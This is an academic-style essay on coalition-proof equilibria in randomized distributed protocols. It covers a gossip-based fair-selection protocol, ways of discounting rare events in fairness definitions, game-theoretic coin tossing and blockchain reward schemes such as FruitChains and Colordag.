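There are at most n agents, so the chance that any of them goes unchecked is at most n/n^(α′γ), which is small if γ is greater than 1/α′. If half the agents are dead and the coalition is small, γ has to be greater than 2.

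Suppose that the outsiders hold at least two different certificates when the coherence phase begins. At least one of these certificates is then held by at most half of the outsiders. Each time a holder pushes that certificate, it reaches an outsider with a different one with probability at least α′/2, and that outsider makes the protocol fail. With 1,000 live agents, a small coalition and q = 14, even if the certificate has only one holder, the chance that all of that holder's pushes miss is about one in 16,000.

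The coalition's size is limited so that enough votes stay secret. A coalition of t members can pull at most tq lists. If t grows more slowly than n/log n, then tq grows more slowly than n, so the lists of a constant fraction of the agents stay private. These agents send on the order of n log n votes to random recipients, which is enough to reach everybody with high probability. For example, a coalition of ten among 1,000 agents can read at most 140 lists. At least 850 outsiders then send 11,900 secret votes in total, and the probability that a given agent receives none of them is about seven in a million.

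#### What a larger coalition can do

Larger coalitions can attack the protocol, although Clementi and colleagues do not give an attack. Suppose that 167 of 1,000 agents collude and that one person owns them all, so they can pool what they learn after every round. They divide the 833 outsiders among themselves and read every outsider's list in the first five rounds of the commitment phase. By then, the probability that no outsider has pulled from a given member is about 1.6 per cent, and the probability that this is true of at least one of the 167 members is about 93 per cent.

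That member can still change its list, because no outsider has seen it. The coalition knows every other vote that its member A will receive, so the uncommitted member adds a vote for A that brings A's total to 0. It then shows the new list to anybody who asks and votes accordingly. No check can detect this, because the certificate contains only real votes that agree with the lists. The coalition wins in about 93 per cent of runs, although its fair share is 17 per cent.

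In large networks where everyone is alive, the same attack succeeds for any coalition that exceeds n/ln n by a fixed percentage. The theorem's limit is therefore about as high as this protocol allows. Longer phases would not raise it, because a coalition of this size finishes reading well before the commitment phase ends.

### Why some member does not gain

The proof compares the actual winner with what Clementi and colleagues call the legitimate winner, the agent that would have won if everyone had kept their word. This is the agent with the lowest total. An outsider's total is the sum of the votes it actually receives. A coalition member's total is the sum it would have if every voter had kept to the list that the voter first showed to an outsider, with zeros for voters who refused to show one.

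In a good run, every live agent is equally likely to be the legitimate winner. Each agent's total includes a vote that the coalition does not know when it chooses its own votes, so the total is completely random. With 1,000 live agents, a coalition of ten therefore has a 1 per cent chance of containing the legitimate winner.

If the legitimate winner is an outsider, the coalition cannot win. A member could beat the outsider only by claiming a lower total than its votes justify, and its certificate would then contradict the list that some voter first showed to an outsider. By then all the outsiders hold the same certificate, and one of them has that list, so the protocol fails.

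The next step is to add up the winning chances of all the colours that the coalition's members support. When the legitimate winner is a member, one of these colours wins with probability at most 1. When it is an outsider, either the protocol fails or that outsider's colour wins. The sum is therefore at most the share of live agents who are either members or outsiders supporting one of these colours. Every member supports one of these colours, so this is the share of all live agents who do, which is also the sum when everybody is honest. Since the coalition cannot raise the sum, it cannot raise the chances of all these colours at once. Making the protocol fail does not help either, because failure is never better than losing.

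Suppose that the coalition consists of four red and six blue agents, in a network of 300 red, 600 blue and 100 green agents.

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if everybody is honest | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chance from runs whose legitimate winner is an outsider | at most 0.296 | at most 0.594 |
| Extra chance needed to gain | more than 0.004 | more than 0.006 |
| Chance needed when a member is the legitimate winner | more than 0.4 | more than 0.6 |

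A member is the legitimate winner in 1 per cent of runs. For both groups to gain, red would have to win more than 40 per cent of those runs and blue more than 60 per cent, which is impossible. So at least one group does not gain.

Clementi and colleagues reach the same contradiction through a longer calculation, which allows for a coalition that wins less often than its share. If the ten members gave up half of their wins to outsiders at random, red would need about 50 per cent of the other half and blue 60 per cent. This assumes that the colours of winning outsiders are always in proportion to their numbers, which may not be true if a coalition withholds a winning certificate only when it prefers the likely replacement. Adding up the chances, as above, covers this case too.

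The proof also has a smaller flaw in how it handles ties. The list of good events for honest runs rules out equal totals, but the list for runs under a deviation does not, and the proof counts a tie for the lowest total as a win for the coalition. The coalition's chance of containing the legitimate winner is therefore slightly higher than its share. Ties are very unlikely, so ruling them out in the second list as well would fix this.

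#### Members who gain at their partners' expense

Even on good runs, the theorem does not rule out a gain for some members of a coalition. An agent states its own colour in its certificate, and the checks cover only the votes. In the example, a blue member with the lowest total could falsely state that it supports red. If all six blue members did this, red's chance would rise from 0.3 to 0.306 and blue's would fall from 0.6 to 0.594. The protocol is therefore not resilient, even if we ignore rare events.

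Payments between members can make such a deal worthwhile. Suppose the coalition has six red members and four blue ones, and the blue members always state red. Red's chance rises by 0.004 and blue's falls by the same amount. The six red members gain 0.024 in total and the four blue ones lose 0.016, so the red members can compensate the blue ones and still gain. This coalition succeeds by the total-payoff test that Goldberg and Hartline use for auctions. The theorem depends on Aumann's assumption that members who would lose refuse to take part.

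In leader election, ten nodes can agree that if any of them wins, it will name a particular one of the ten as leader. That node's chance of becoming leader rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the other nine nodes' chances fall to zero. But if one person owns all ten nodes, the owner gains nothing, because the chance that one of the ten becomes leader is still 1 in 100.

### Discarding the runs in which the deviator wins

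The definition requires only that the runs the defender leaves out be rare, so he can leave out the very runs in which a deviation succeeds.

In a leader election among 10,000 agents, each agent has a fair chance of 1 in 10,000. Suppose a flawed protocol lets one agent raise its chance to 1 in 100 by deviating. The defender lets G′ contain all the runs in which this agent does not win, which have probability 0.99, or 1 − 1/n^(1/2). In these runs the agent's payoff is never above 0, while its average payoff from following the protocol is 1/10,000. The inequality therefore holds, even though deviating makes the agent a hundred times more likely to win. If the flaw raises the chance from 1/n to 1/√n at every network size, the whole family of protocols satisfies the definition.

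The test is even weaker for larger coalitions. The members' chances of becoming leader add up to at most 1, so in a coalition of 100, at least one member has at most a 1 in 100 chance of winning. The defender can name this member and discard the runs in which it wins. Even if the 100 agents controlled every election and shared the wins equally, the protocol would pass this test, as long as honest runs rarely fail. For leader election, the definition as written therefore does not restrict coalitions of at least n^c agents, for any constant c above 0, which includes coalitions of √n agents.

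The defender has less room when a colour has many supporters. Suppose a deviation raises red's chance from 0.3 to 0.35. The defender would have to discard more than 7 per cent of all runs, all of them wins for red, to bring the average back to 0.3. The definition does not allow this in large networks, because the share of discarded runs has to shrink as n grows. The gap therefore matters most when fair chances are small, as in leader election.

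#### Why the proof does not rely on this

Clementi and colleagues specify the good events before considering any particular deviation. The events concern who pulls whose list, whether certificates agree and who receives secret votes. None is defined by which colour wins, and the proof never discards a run because a deviator won it.

Apart from ties, a lone deviator in leader election therefore wins at most its fair share of the good runs, so its chance over all runs is at most about 1/n plus the probability of a bad run. The designer can make bad runs as rare as necessary by increasing γ. With 10,000 live agents and 28 rounds per phase, the chance that anybody's list goes unchecked is about 7 in a billion, and the chance that secret votes fail to reach somebody is similar. The proof thus establishes more than the definition requires, since with these parameters it rules out a rise in the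 deviator's chance of winning from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

#### A better wording

The definition can require what the proof already provides. It could say that a protocol is a high-probability t-strong equilibrium if there is a list of events, fixed along with the protocol and stated without reference to the winning colour, such that for all colours, coalitions of up to t agents and deviations:

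- the probability that any event on the list fails is at most 1/n², and
- over the runs in which all the events happen, some member has no higher expected payoff than over the good honest runs.

Fixing the list in advance is not enough. Each certificate includes its author's name, so an event such as "no certificate from a coalition member reaches everybody" concerns only messages. Yet it excludes every run that the coalition wins. Limiting the probability of the excluded runs to 1/n² prevents this. With 10,000 agents, the defender could discard only one run in 100 million, which would hardly change an average of 1 in 100. By the limit derived above, the member w could gain at most 2(1 + χ)/n² over all runs. If χ is 0, this is 0.02 per cent of a fair chance in leader election.

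The gossip protocol would need a small change to meet this standard. Votes range from 1 to n³, so the chance that at least two agents have equal totals is about 1/(2n), which is too high. The votes could instead range up to n⁴, which would make each one about a third longer. Alternatively, the protocol could require only that the lowest total be unique, since the chance of a tie for lowest is about 1/(2n²).

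### Coalitions that form during the run

The definition requires the coalition to be fixed before the run, and the theorem covers only such coalitions. The members may still adapt their plan during the run. For example, ten colluders can wait to see which of them has escaped all outside checks and let that one cheat. The theorem covers this because all ten are in the coalition from the start. It does not cover an organiser who watches the run and then recruits whichever agents turn out to be useful.

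The difference is large in the gossip protocol. With 1,000 agents and q = 14, an agent's list has about 14 readers on average, but in about five runs out of six at least one agent has four or fewer. Connections reveal the callers' true identifiers, so this agent knows who its readers are. If it persuades them to join, nobody outside the group can refute a false vote from it, and the group can choose the winner. For any group of five chosen beforehand, the chance that it has a member whose list nobody outside the group has read is only about four in a million.

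The recruits may have good reasons to accept, even if they support different colours. Suppose the group contains red and blue agents but no green ones. It can use a shared random number to let red win with probability 0.35 and blue with probability 0.65. The probability that each member's colour wins then rises by 0.05, at the expense of the green agents. In leader election, each of the five would have a chance of 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 1,000.

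An exact strong equilibrium would rule out such late recruitment. In *All-Stage Strong Correlated Equilibrium*, Heller (2009) proves this for players who receive instructions from a go-between or through a series of signals. If no coalition can profit from a deviation planned before the signals arrive, none can profit from one planned later. If a group could gain by deviating after some event, it could agree in advance to deviate if that event happens and to follow the instructions otherwise. This plan would give every member a positive gain on average, however rare the event, so the original profile would not have been a strong equilibrium.

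The argument fails once we ignore rare events. A fixed group of five red agents can plan to cheat whenever some member is read by nobody outside the group, which gains each member about three millionths. An exact equilibrium rules out this gain, but the high-probability version allows it. Yet there are more than eight trillion groups of five, and in most runs at least one of them has the chance to cheat.

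#### Static and adaptive adversaries

Cryptographers have long made a similar distinction for attackers who want to disrupt or bias a protocol. In *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Park (2015) describe a static adversary as one that chooses which players to corrupt before the protocol begins, and an adaptive adversary as one that may choose them while the protocol runs. They point out that electing a leader to decide the result is unsuitable against an adaptive adversary, because it can wait and corrupt the leader.

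The gossip protocol has this weakness. At the end of the voting phase, each agent knows its own total, and an agent with an unusually low total knows that it will probably win. Anyone who found and captured that agent before it wrote its certificate could make it state any colour. Under the payoffs that Clementi and colleagues assume, the agent would not agree to this voluntarily unless its own colour benefited, but it might do so for a bribe.

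Protocols may tolerate fewer corrupt players when the adversary is adaptive. When players toss a common coin by public messages, known protocols withstand static adversaries that control a constant fraction of the players. The simple method of taking the majority of everybody's random bits withstands adaptive adversaries only if they control at most on the order of √n of the n players, or about 1,000 in a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no one-round protocol can do better against an adversary that sees a round's messages before deciding whose to replace.

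Byzantine agreement also takes longer against an adaptive adversary. According to *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025), on the order of log n rounds are enough against a static adversary that controls somewhat less than a third of the nodes. Against an adaptive one that controls t nodes, every protocol needs at least on the order of t/√(n log n) rounds, which grows almost as fast as √n when t is a constant fraction of the nodes. The paper's new protocol takes on the order of t² log n/n rounds when t is small. For t up to about √n, that is at most on the order of log n rounds, so protection against small adaptive groups need not take much time.

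The number of messages may be a greater obstacle for a gossip protocol. *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (2018) considers a strong adversary that can corrupt a node after seeing its message and delete the message before it arrives. If this adversary can corrupt f nodes, any agreement protocol must send at least on the order of f² messages on average. When f is a constant fraction of the n nodes, this is on the order of n² messages, which the gossip protocol is designed to avoid. If the adversary cannot delete sent messages, fewer are enough under standard cryptographic and setup assumptions.

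These lower bounds concern attackers whose goal is to disrupt the protocol. Rational agents that do not benefit from the protocol's failure are easier to deal with, so the bounds do not rule out a gossip protocol that withstands coalitions recruited during the run.

Anonymous pulls would make lying alone risky and a coalition harder to recruit. An agent would have to ask those that pulled its vote to come forward, and one of them might keep silent and expose the false vote in the verification phase.

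## Other ways to discount rare events

The high-probability equilibrium leaves rare runs out of the comparison. Other researchers either keep them in but tolerate a small average gain, or limit what a coalition can gain in almost every run. A deviation that gains a millionth in every run has the same average gain as one that gains 1 in one run out of a million and nothing otherwise, but players may react very differently to the two. In the gossip protocol, the unchecked member, whose list of votes no outsider has copied, gains a lot in very few runs.

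### A small average gain

The simplest relaxation is to ignore average gains of up to ε. Abraham and colleagues apply this to coalitions. A profile σ is ε-k-resilient if, for every coalition C of at most k players, every joint strategy τ_C and every member i of C:

u_i(τ_C, σ_−C) ≤ u_i(σ) + ε.

With ε = 0, this is k-resilience. The unchecked red agent gains about six ten-millionths on average by lying, so its lie is harmless by this standard if ε is one millionth.

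Covering deals between coalition members requires a larger ε. In good runs of the gossip protocol, a coalition of t agents can decide the result only if one of them is the legitimate winner, which has probability t/n. A member's chance of success can therefore rise by at most (t − 1)/n, plus a small amount for bad runs. For ten agents out of 1,000, (t − 1)/n is 0.009. Under the theorem's limit on coalition size, and for a fixed penalty χ, the possible gain shrinks to zero as the network grows, so the gossip protocol is ε-t-resilient for an ever smaller ε, although it is not t-resilient.

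A gain of 0.009 can still matter a great deal, since in leader election among 1,000 agents it is nine times a fair share.

A small error can also grow when one protocol is part of another. Yifrach and Mansour call a leader election ε-k-unbiased if no coalition of k processors can raise any processor's chance of election above 1/n + ε. The processors can toss a coin by electing a leader and checking whether its number is even, but the errors for the even numbers add up, so the bias can reach nε/2. With 1,024 processors and ε = 0.0001, the coin may come up heads 55 per cent of the time.

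Ten coin tosses can select one of 1,024 leaders. If a coalition can raise the chance of either side to 0.51 on each toss, a given leader's chance rises from 0.00098 to 0.51^10, or about 0.0012. This calculation assumes that the tosses are independent, an assumption that Yifrach and Mansour themselves call debatable.

### Coin tosses with a dishonest majority

Cryptographers usually require that nobody can bias a coin toss in any direction. Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol achieves this if half the players may collude. In a protocol with r rounds, the colluders can always bias the result by on the order of 1/r.

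For two players, a protocol by Blum avoids the problem by giving a weaker guarantee. Each player commits to a random bit, as if sealing it in an envelope, and then both reveal their bits. The result is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ, and a player who refuses to reveal loses. A player can therefore bias the toss, but only in the opponent's favour.

*Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2018) extends this idea to more players. Each player publicly bets on whether a coin toss will give 0 or 1, and gets a payoff of 1 if the bet is right and 0 otherwise. If everyone is honest, both results are equally likely. The paper compares three standards of fairness, which all ignore negligible changes in expected payoffs. A change is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/κ^c for every constant c as the security parameter κ, such as the length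 of the cryptographic keys, grows.

- Under maximin fairness, no coalition can lower an honest player's expected payoff.
- Under cooperative-strategy-proofness, or CSP-fairness, no coalition can raise its members' total expected payoff.
- Under strong Nash fairness, no coalition can raise the expected payoff of every member.

CSP-fairness uses the same total-payoff test as Goldberg and Hartline's auctions, and strong Nash fairness is Aumann's condition with a negligible tolerance. Whether each is achievable depends on the bets. The table covers three or more players with limited computing power, where up to all but one of them may collude.

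| Standard | One player bets against all the others | At least two players bet on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin fairness | Possible only if cheats can do nothing worse than stop early | Impossible |
| CSP-fairness | Possible | Impossible |
| Strong Nash fairness | Possible | Possible |

Strong Nash fairness is easy to achieve because, as in the fair random choice with two colours, a coalition with members on both sides is harmless. It is enough for one player from each side to run Blum's protocol. But the protocol is not safe if coalition members can pay each other. Suppose three players bet on 1 and two on 0. The player tossing for 0 colludes with two who bet on 1, and refuses to open his envelope. The result is then 1, and the three members' expected total rises from 1.5 to 2. If the two winners pay him 0.75 between them, all three are better off. The other player who bet on 0 is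 certain to lose, so the protocol is not maximin fair either.

When only one player bets on 0, a different protocol is CSP-fair. All the players commit to random bits, then the lone player opens first and the others follow. If any of the others refuses to open, the result is 0. Otherwise, the parity of the opened bits determines the result. The lone player has to open before seeing anyone else's bit, so refusing gives him no advantage. The others may know the result before they open, but they can only change it to 0, which they don't want.

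Chung and colleagues also consider a version of coalition-proofness that counts only self-enforcing coalitions but judges them by their total payoff. For coin tosses, this version is equivalent to strong Nash fairness.

Later research has further studied when CSP-fairness is possible. According to Thyagarajan, Wu and Soni (2024), Wu, Asharov and Shi (2022) fully determined when game-theoretic fairness is achievable for coin tosses with two outcomes. *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* (Zhang and Wu, 2025) considers more general preferences, because earlier work assumed that each player prefers exactly one of the possible outcomes.

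### Temptations that arise during a run

Leader election is easier than a coin toss with two outcomes, because each player wants a different result. In a tournament, players meet in pairs and run Blum's protocol, and the winners advance until one is left. With 1,024 players, this takes ten rounds of matches. The tournament is CSP-fair and maximin fair against coalitions of any size, with negligible error.

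Chung and colleagues look for faster leader election protocols and accept a larger error in exchange. A protocol is (1 − ε)-CSP-fair if a coalition A of the n players wins with probability at most |A|/((1 − ε)n). For 1,000 players and ε = 1 per cent, a coalition of ten may win with probability 0.0101 instead of 0.01. Their protocol takes on the order of log log n rounds to bring the error close to zero against any coalition that leaves out a small fraction of the players.

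They measure gains relative to the fair share, and a faster design that they reject shows why. Each player posts one bit, a public random function of all the bits picks a small committee, and the committee holds a tournament. A large coalition can't gain much this way, because almost any committee contains roughly the coalition's fair share of members. But a single player who posts last can try both values of its bit and pick the better one, which nearly doubles its chance of winning. With 1,000 players, that is a gain of only about 0.001, so an additive limit of 0.01 would allow it.

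The gain from the unchecked member's lie is still small by the relative standard. In leader election among 1,000 agents, the lie raises a lone agent's chance of winning from 0.001 to about 0.00100084, an increase of less than 0.1 per cent. The gossip protocol therefore tolerates it if ε is 0.1 per cent.

Chung and colleagues still consider this standard flawed, because it can hide a rare but strong incentive to cheat. Suppose Alice and Bob run Blum's protocol, except that with probability ε Bob sends Alice his secret bit at the start, which lets her win for certain. Before the run, her chance of winning is at most (1 + ε)/2, only slightly more than fair, but once Bob has revealed his bit, she has every reason to cheat.

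They propose sequential fairness to rule this out. Consider any strategy by which a coalition might depart from the protocol at some point, after seeing what has happened so far. The protocol is sequentially (1 − ε)-CSP-fair if one of two conditions holds:

- the coalition departs from the protocol only with negligible probability, or
- over the runs in which it departs, its chance of winning is at most 1/(1 − ε) times what it would have been if it had kept to the protocol, plus a negligible amount.

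The coalition must also be able to recognise its opportunity with limited computing power. A chance to cheat that it could find only by breaking the encryption does not count.

The unchecked member is in almost the same situation as Alice. In leader election among 1,000 agents, its chance of being elected rises from about 0.001 to nearly 1 in the runs where it can lie, so ε would have to be 0.999. It can lie with probability on the order of 1/n², which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The gossip protocol with phases of log n rounds therefore fails the sequential test, although it passes the ordinary one.

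The distinction disappears when ε is negligible. Chung and colleagues prove that any protocol fair up to a negligible error is also sequentially fair up to a negligible error. A definition can allow a rare profitable opportunity only if it tolerates an average gain large enough to cover it.

### Bounds that hold in single runs

Research on cryptocurrencies often limits what a coalition gains in almost every run, not just on average. Bitcoin miners compete to solve computational puzzles, and whoever solves one may add a block of transactions to a chain and collect a reward. If the chain splits, miners continue the longest branch, and blocks on the other branches earn nothing. In selfish mining, a coalition can exploit this rule by holding back its own blocks and releasing them when they displace other miners' blocks.

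Suppose a coalition has 40 per cent of the computing power and its blocks always reach the other miners first. While it produces 40 blocks, the others produce 60, and each of its blocks can displace one of theirs. The chain therefore grows by 60 blocks, 40 of them the coalition's, which gives it 67 per cent of the rewards instead of 40. For a coalition with just under half the computing power, the share of the rewards is nearly twice its share of the computing power.

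#### FruitChains

*FruitChains* (Pass and Shi, 2017) changes what miners earn rewards for. Miners search for both blocks and "fruit", which are easier to find. A fruit earns a reward if a block on the longest chain refers to it before the fruit goes stale. Displacing an honest miner's block does little harm to other miners' income, because a later honest block can refer to the same fruit.

Pass and Shi prove that the protocol is δ-approximately fair. Except with negligible probability, any group of honest miners with a fraction φ of the computing power gets at least a fraction (1 − δ)φ of the rewards in every sufficiently long stretch of the chain. The required length is proportional to κ/δ, so a smaller δ requires a longer stretch. They conclude that no coalition with less than half of the computing power can increase its rewards by more than a factor of 1 + 3δ by deviating, and call this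 a coalition-safe 3δ-Nash equilibrium.

Approximate fairness limits what a coalition can gain by deviating. Suppose the coalition has a fraction ρ of the power. However it deviates, the honest miners get at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ), so the coalition gets at most ρ + δ(1 − ρ). If it follows the protocol, it gets at least (1 − δ)ρ. These two bounds differ by exactly δ. With δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.4, they are 0.406 and 0.396, a factor of about 1.025, which is within Pass and Shi's limit of 1.03. But with ρ = 0.01 they are 0.0199 and 0.0099, a factor of about 2, so for small coalitions the factor of 1 + 3δ does not follow from approximate fairness alone.

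#### Rewards in the eyes of others

In a cryptocurrency, no outside authority pays the rewards. A miner has only the rewards recorded in the other participants' copies of the chain, and these copies may differ. *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* (Kiayias and Stouka, 2020) therefore defines a coalition's highest payoff, U_max, and its lowest payoff, U_min, over the views of all participants outside it.

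They then consider two independent runs. In one, the coalition follows the protocol but may deliver its messages before everyone else's. In the other, it deviates as it likes. The protocol is a (t, ε, ε′)-equilibrium with virtual payoffs if, for every coalition of at most t participants and every deviation,

U_max(deviating run) ≤ U_min(honest run) + ε·|U_min(honest run)| + ε′

with overwhelming probability. The coalition has to gain very little even if one participant's view is as favourable as possible to the deviation and another's as unfavourable as possible to honesty. *On the (De)centralization of FruitChains* (2023) restates this definition and describes the equilibrium as tighter the closer ε and ε′ are to zero.

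Kiayias and Stouka object to averages because miners take part for a long time and may care about how much their income varies. Under their definition, a deviation breaks the equilibrium if it brings a much higher payoff with non-negligible probability. They count the coalition's joint payoff because a coalition of computers may well belong to a single miner.

Their results also depend on whether the coalition wants to maximise its total reward, its reward minus the cost of computing, or its share of all rewards. The table gives the largest coalition that each protocol withstands among n participants with equal computing power.

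| Protocol | Total reward, with or without costs | Share of all rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin with fixed puzzle difficulty | n − 1 | Not an equilibrium |
| Bitcoin with adjustable difficulty | Not an equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| FruitChains | n − 1 | Fewer than n/2 |

A Bitcoin miner that cares only about how many of its own blocks are on the chain has no reason to withhold any. The number it finds depends only on its computing power, and a withheld block may end up on a losing branch. The guarantee is approximate, with ε = 4δ₁(1 + s) + s, where s is the expected number of blocks per round and δ₁ is a small constant. If both are 0.01, the coalition may gain about 5 per cent.

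If the difficulty of the puzzles adjusts to the chain's growth rate, selfish mining slows the chain and so makes the puzzles easier. The coalition then finds blocks faster, which increases its total reward as well as its share. If miners care about their share, selfish mining benefits the coalition whether or not the difficulty adjusts. Kiayias and Stouka use these differences to explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether Bitcoin rewards honest behaviour. In the other cases, they assume that the difficulty is fixed, that messages arrive within a round, and that the coalition chooses its members and its spending on computing power at the start. Where the table includes costs, the reward must also cover the cost of computing.

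For FruitChains, they express the limit on the gain in a coalition's share as an additive δ, which matches the calculation above.

#### Why one draw is not enough

This definition cannot apply directly to a one-shot draw such as the fair random choice. Suppose red has 30 per cent of the supporters and everybody follows a perfectly fair protocol. In two independent runs, red loses the first and wins the second with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A red agent's payoff is then 0 in the first run and 1 in the second, so the inequality fails for any ε′ below 1, whatever ε is, although nobody has deviated. Even in leader election among 1,000 agents, a given agent loses the first run and wins the second with probability about 0.001, which is not negligible.

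The comparison makes sense only if each run contains many draws, so that luck averages out. Suppose a run has 10,000 fair draws and the payoff is the fraction that red wins. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this fraction is more than 0.05 higher in one honest run than in another is at most e^(−25), or about one in 70 billion. In leader election the tolerance has to be much smaller than 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.0001, similar certainty takes roughly ten million draws.

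In a run of 10,000 draws, a given agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of going unchecked even once. If it goes unchecked and lies, it wins at most one extra draw, far below the tolerance of 500. The lie is therefore within the tolerance of the repeated game, even though the agent can lie at every such opportunity with hardly any risk.

### A best response in almost every run

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2023), in *Colordag*, argue that a small gain is the wrong thing to tolerate. They describe a deviation from FruitChains in which a miner refers only to its own fruit when it produces a block. Other miners' fruit are then slightly more likely to go stale, which raises the miner's share of the rewards. The deviation is never worse for the miner than following the protocol and is sometimes better. If all miners are small and all do this, few of them will produce a block in time to refer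 to their own fruit, and the chain may record transactions arbitrarily slowly.

Pass and Shi's definition treats such a gain as insignificant, and an economist might add that even a small effort to change the software would outweigh it. That defence is weaker if someone distributes modified software, so that miners can switch without effort. Limiting a deviator's gain also does not limit the harm done when everyone deviates. But the argument depends on miners caring about their share, because a miner paid a flat amount per fruit gains nothing when somebody else's fruit goes stale.

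#### The definition

In Colordag's model, a scheduler decides which miner produces each block, at random and in proportion to computing power, and how long messages take to arrive. A history is one complete sequence of events. A strategy profile σ is an ε-sure Nash equilibrium if, for each player i, there is a set H_i of histories with probability at least 1 − ε such that, for every other strategy σ′_i,

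u_i(σ | H_i) ≥ u_i((σ′_i, σ_−i) | H_i).

The set must depend only on the scheduler's choices, so the players cannot change its probability. For instance, if ten miners have equal power, miner 1 produces the first block and miner 2 the second in 1 per cent of histories, whatever the miners do.

If payoffs lie between m and M, an ε-sure equilibrium is also an (M − m)ε-equilibrium, because a deviation can gain only outside H_i, and at most M − m there. The converse is false. Suppose a single player gets a payoff of 0 for choosing 0 and ε for choosing 1. Choosing 0 is an ε-equilibrium, but it is not an ε′-sure equilibrium for any ε′ below 1, since choosing 1 is better in every history.

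The high-probability equilibrium of Clementi and colleagues allows a different set of runs for each deviation, whereas the same H_i has to work against all deviations. That requirement limits, but doesn't remove, the defender's freedom to discard whichever runs a particular deviator wins. If a flaw in a leader election lets an agent win whenever some random number falls into a range of probability 0.01, a defender can exclude exactly those histories when ε is 0.01. ε therefore has to be much smaller than a player's fair chance of winning.

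#### How Colordag meets it

Colordag assigns each block a random colour and calculates rewards separately for each colour. Honest miners sometimes produce two blocks at nearly the same time, which splits the chain, but these blocks seldom have the same colour. If two acceptable blocks of one colour occupy the same position, neither earns anything. Blocks added long after the chain has moved on are not acceptable, so they neither earn rewards nor affect older ones.

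A miner can thus cancel another miner's reward only by giving up one of its own. Suppose it has 40 of 100 blocks and uses 10 to cancel 10 of the other miners' blocks. It then has 30 of the remaining 80, and its share falls from 40 to 37.5 per cent. Cancelling rewards in this way lowers the share of any miner with less than half of the blocks. Abraham and colleagues treat a coalition as one miner, so the result covers any coalition with less than half of the computing power.

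The proof requires every miner to stay safely below half of the blocks in every sufficiently long stretch, so Colordag is an ε-sure equilibrium only for suitable parameters. Abraham and colleagues give an example with a miner that has 49 per cent of the power, an ε of one in ten million and a minimum stretch of 10,000 blocks. This stretch is too short because the miner must produce fewer than 49.5 per cent of the blocks in every such stretch, and by luck alone it will exceed that in about one in six. With the other parameters unchanged, the inequality in the proof requires about 5.7 million blocks. The theorem still holds, since the stretch can be as long as necessary, but miners would have to wait longer for their rewards to become final. Abraham and colleagues expect much smaller values to work against realistic miners, who, unlike those in the proof, cannot foresee the scheduler's choices.

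A post on the blog Decentralized Thoughts says that following Colordag is almost surely a strict best response, meaning better than any alternative. The paper makes a weaker claim, noting that the equilibrium is not strict because a miner who knows the history can deviate in ways that change nothing.

#### Does the charge also apply to rare opportunities?

The deviation from FruitChains does not by itself prove that FruitChains fails the ε-sure test. An ignored fruit goes stale only if no honest miner refers to it in time, which is very unlikely if the deviators have less than half of the mining power. In all other histories, ignoring it brings no lasting advantage, so if we leave out the rare histories, this deviation is no better than following the protocol. FruitChains would still fail if some other deviation gained a little in ordinary histories.

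A similar objection may apply to Colordag in its own model. The proof allows a deviator to know the future, so a deviator could follow the protocol except in the rare histories where cheating would earn it more. It would never do worse than by always following the protocol, and might sometimes do better. A real miner can't do this, because it has to risk its rewards before knowing whether the attempt will succeed. What matters in practice is whether a player can recognise a rare opportunity in time to use it.

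In the gossip protocol, an agent can tell whether it is being checked, because it sees who pulls its list. Apart from the small risk of a tie, lying only when unchecked is never worse than honesty and occasionally much better. The argument against FruitChains therefore also applies to the gossip protocol, but the ε-sure definition permits the lie. H_i can consist of all the runs in which some outsider pulls agent i's list, and with 1,000 agents these runs have a total probability of more than 0.999999. Only the other agents' random choices determine whether a run is in H_i.

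It is harder to say whether the gossip protocol as a whole is an ε-sure equilibrium. The proof by Clementi and colleagues also requires each agent to receive a vote that the deviators have not seen. The votes they have seen depend on whose lists they decide to pull, so this condition cannot be part of H_i as it stands.

### What separates the definitions

The table compares how each definition treats a tiny gain in every run and a large gain in rare runs, such as the unchecked member's. Its entries for the high-probability equilibrium use the stricter wording, in which the protocol's designer fixes the good events in advance.

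| Definition | Payoffs compared | Whose gain counts | Tiny gain in every run | Large gain in rare runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-k-resilient | Average over all runs | Any member's | Allowed up to ε | Allowed if the average gain is at most ε |
| (1 − ε)-CSP-fair | Average over all runs | The total | Allowed within the factor | Allowed if the average gain is within the factor |
| Sequentially (1 − ε)-CSP-fair | Average over runs with a deviation | The total | Allowed within the factor | Allowed only if negligibly rare |
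| Strong Nash fair | Average over all runs | Every member must gain | Allowed only if negligible | Allowed only if the average gain is negligible |
| Equilibrium with virtual payoffs | Two single runs | The total | Allowed within ε and ε′ | Allowed only if negligibly rare |
| ε-sure | Average over a fixed set of runs | The player's, who may stand for a coalition | Not allowed | Allowed |
| High-probability t-strong | Average over good runs | Every member must gain | Not allowed | Allowed |

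The definitions that average over all runs do not distinguish a gain that arises rarely from a small gain that arises all the time. The ε-sure and high-probability definitions allow the rare gain but not the small, constant one, and sequential fairness does the reverse. Sequential fairness therefore suits players who may reconsider during a run, while the ε-sure definition suits players who choose their software beforehand and cannot tell when an opportunity to cheat has arisen.

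In the gossip protocol, it matters whose gain counts even in good runs. When the blue members of the earlier coalition of six red and four blue agents state red, the coalition's total rises from 4.2 to 4.208. A relative tolerance of 0.2 per cent would allow this gain, but it is too large for a negligible tolerance. Longer phases do not remove the gain, because the deal works in ordinary runs.

The risk of an unchecked list becomes negligible if the phases are longer. With γ log n rounds, the chance that nobody pulls a given list shrinks like a fixed power of 1/n, which is not negligible for any constant γ. With about (ln n)² rounds, it shrinks like 1/n^(ln n), which is faster than any fixed power. For 1,000 agents, increasing each phase from 14 rounds to 48 reduces the chance from about one in a million to about one in 10^21. The random votes would also need more digits to make ties negligible.

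The longer phases would make the lie acceptable even under sequential fairness, and the running time would still grow much more slowly than the network. But a coalition could read more lists, so the limit on its size would have to fall from order n/log n to order n/log² n.
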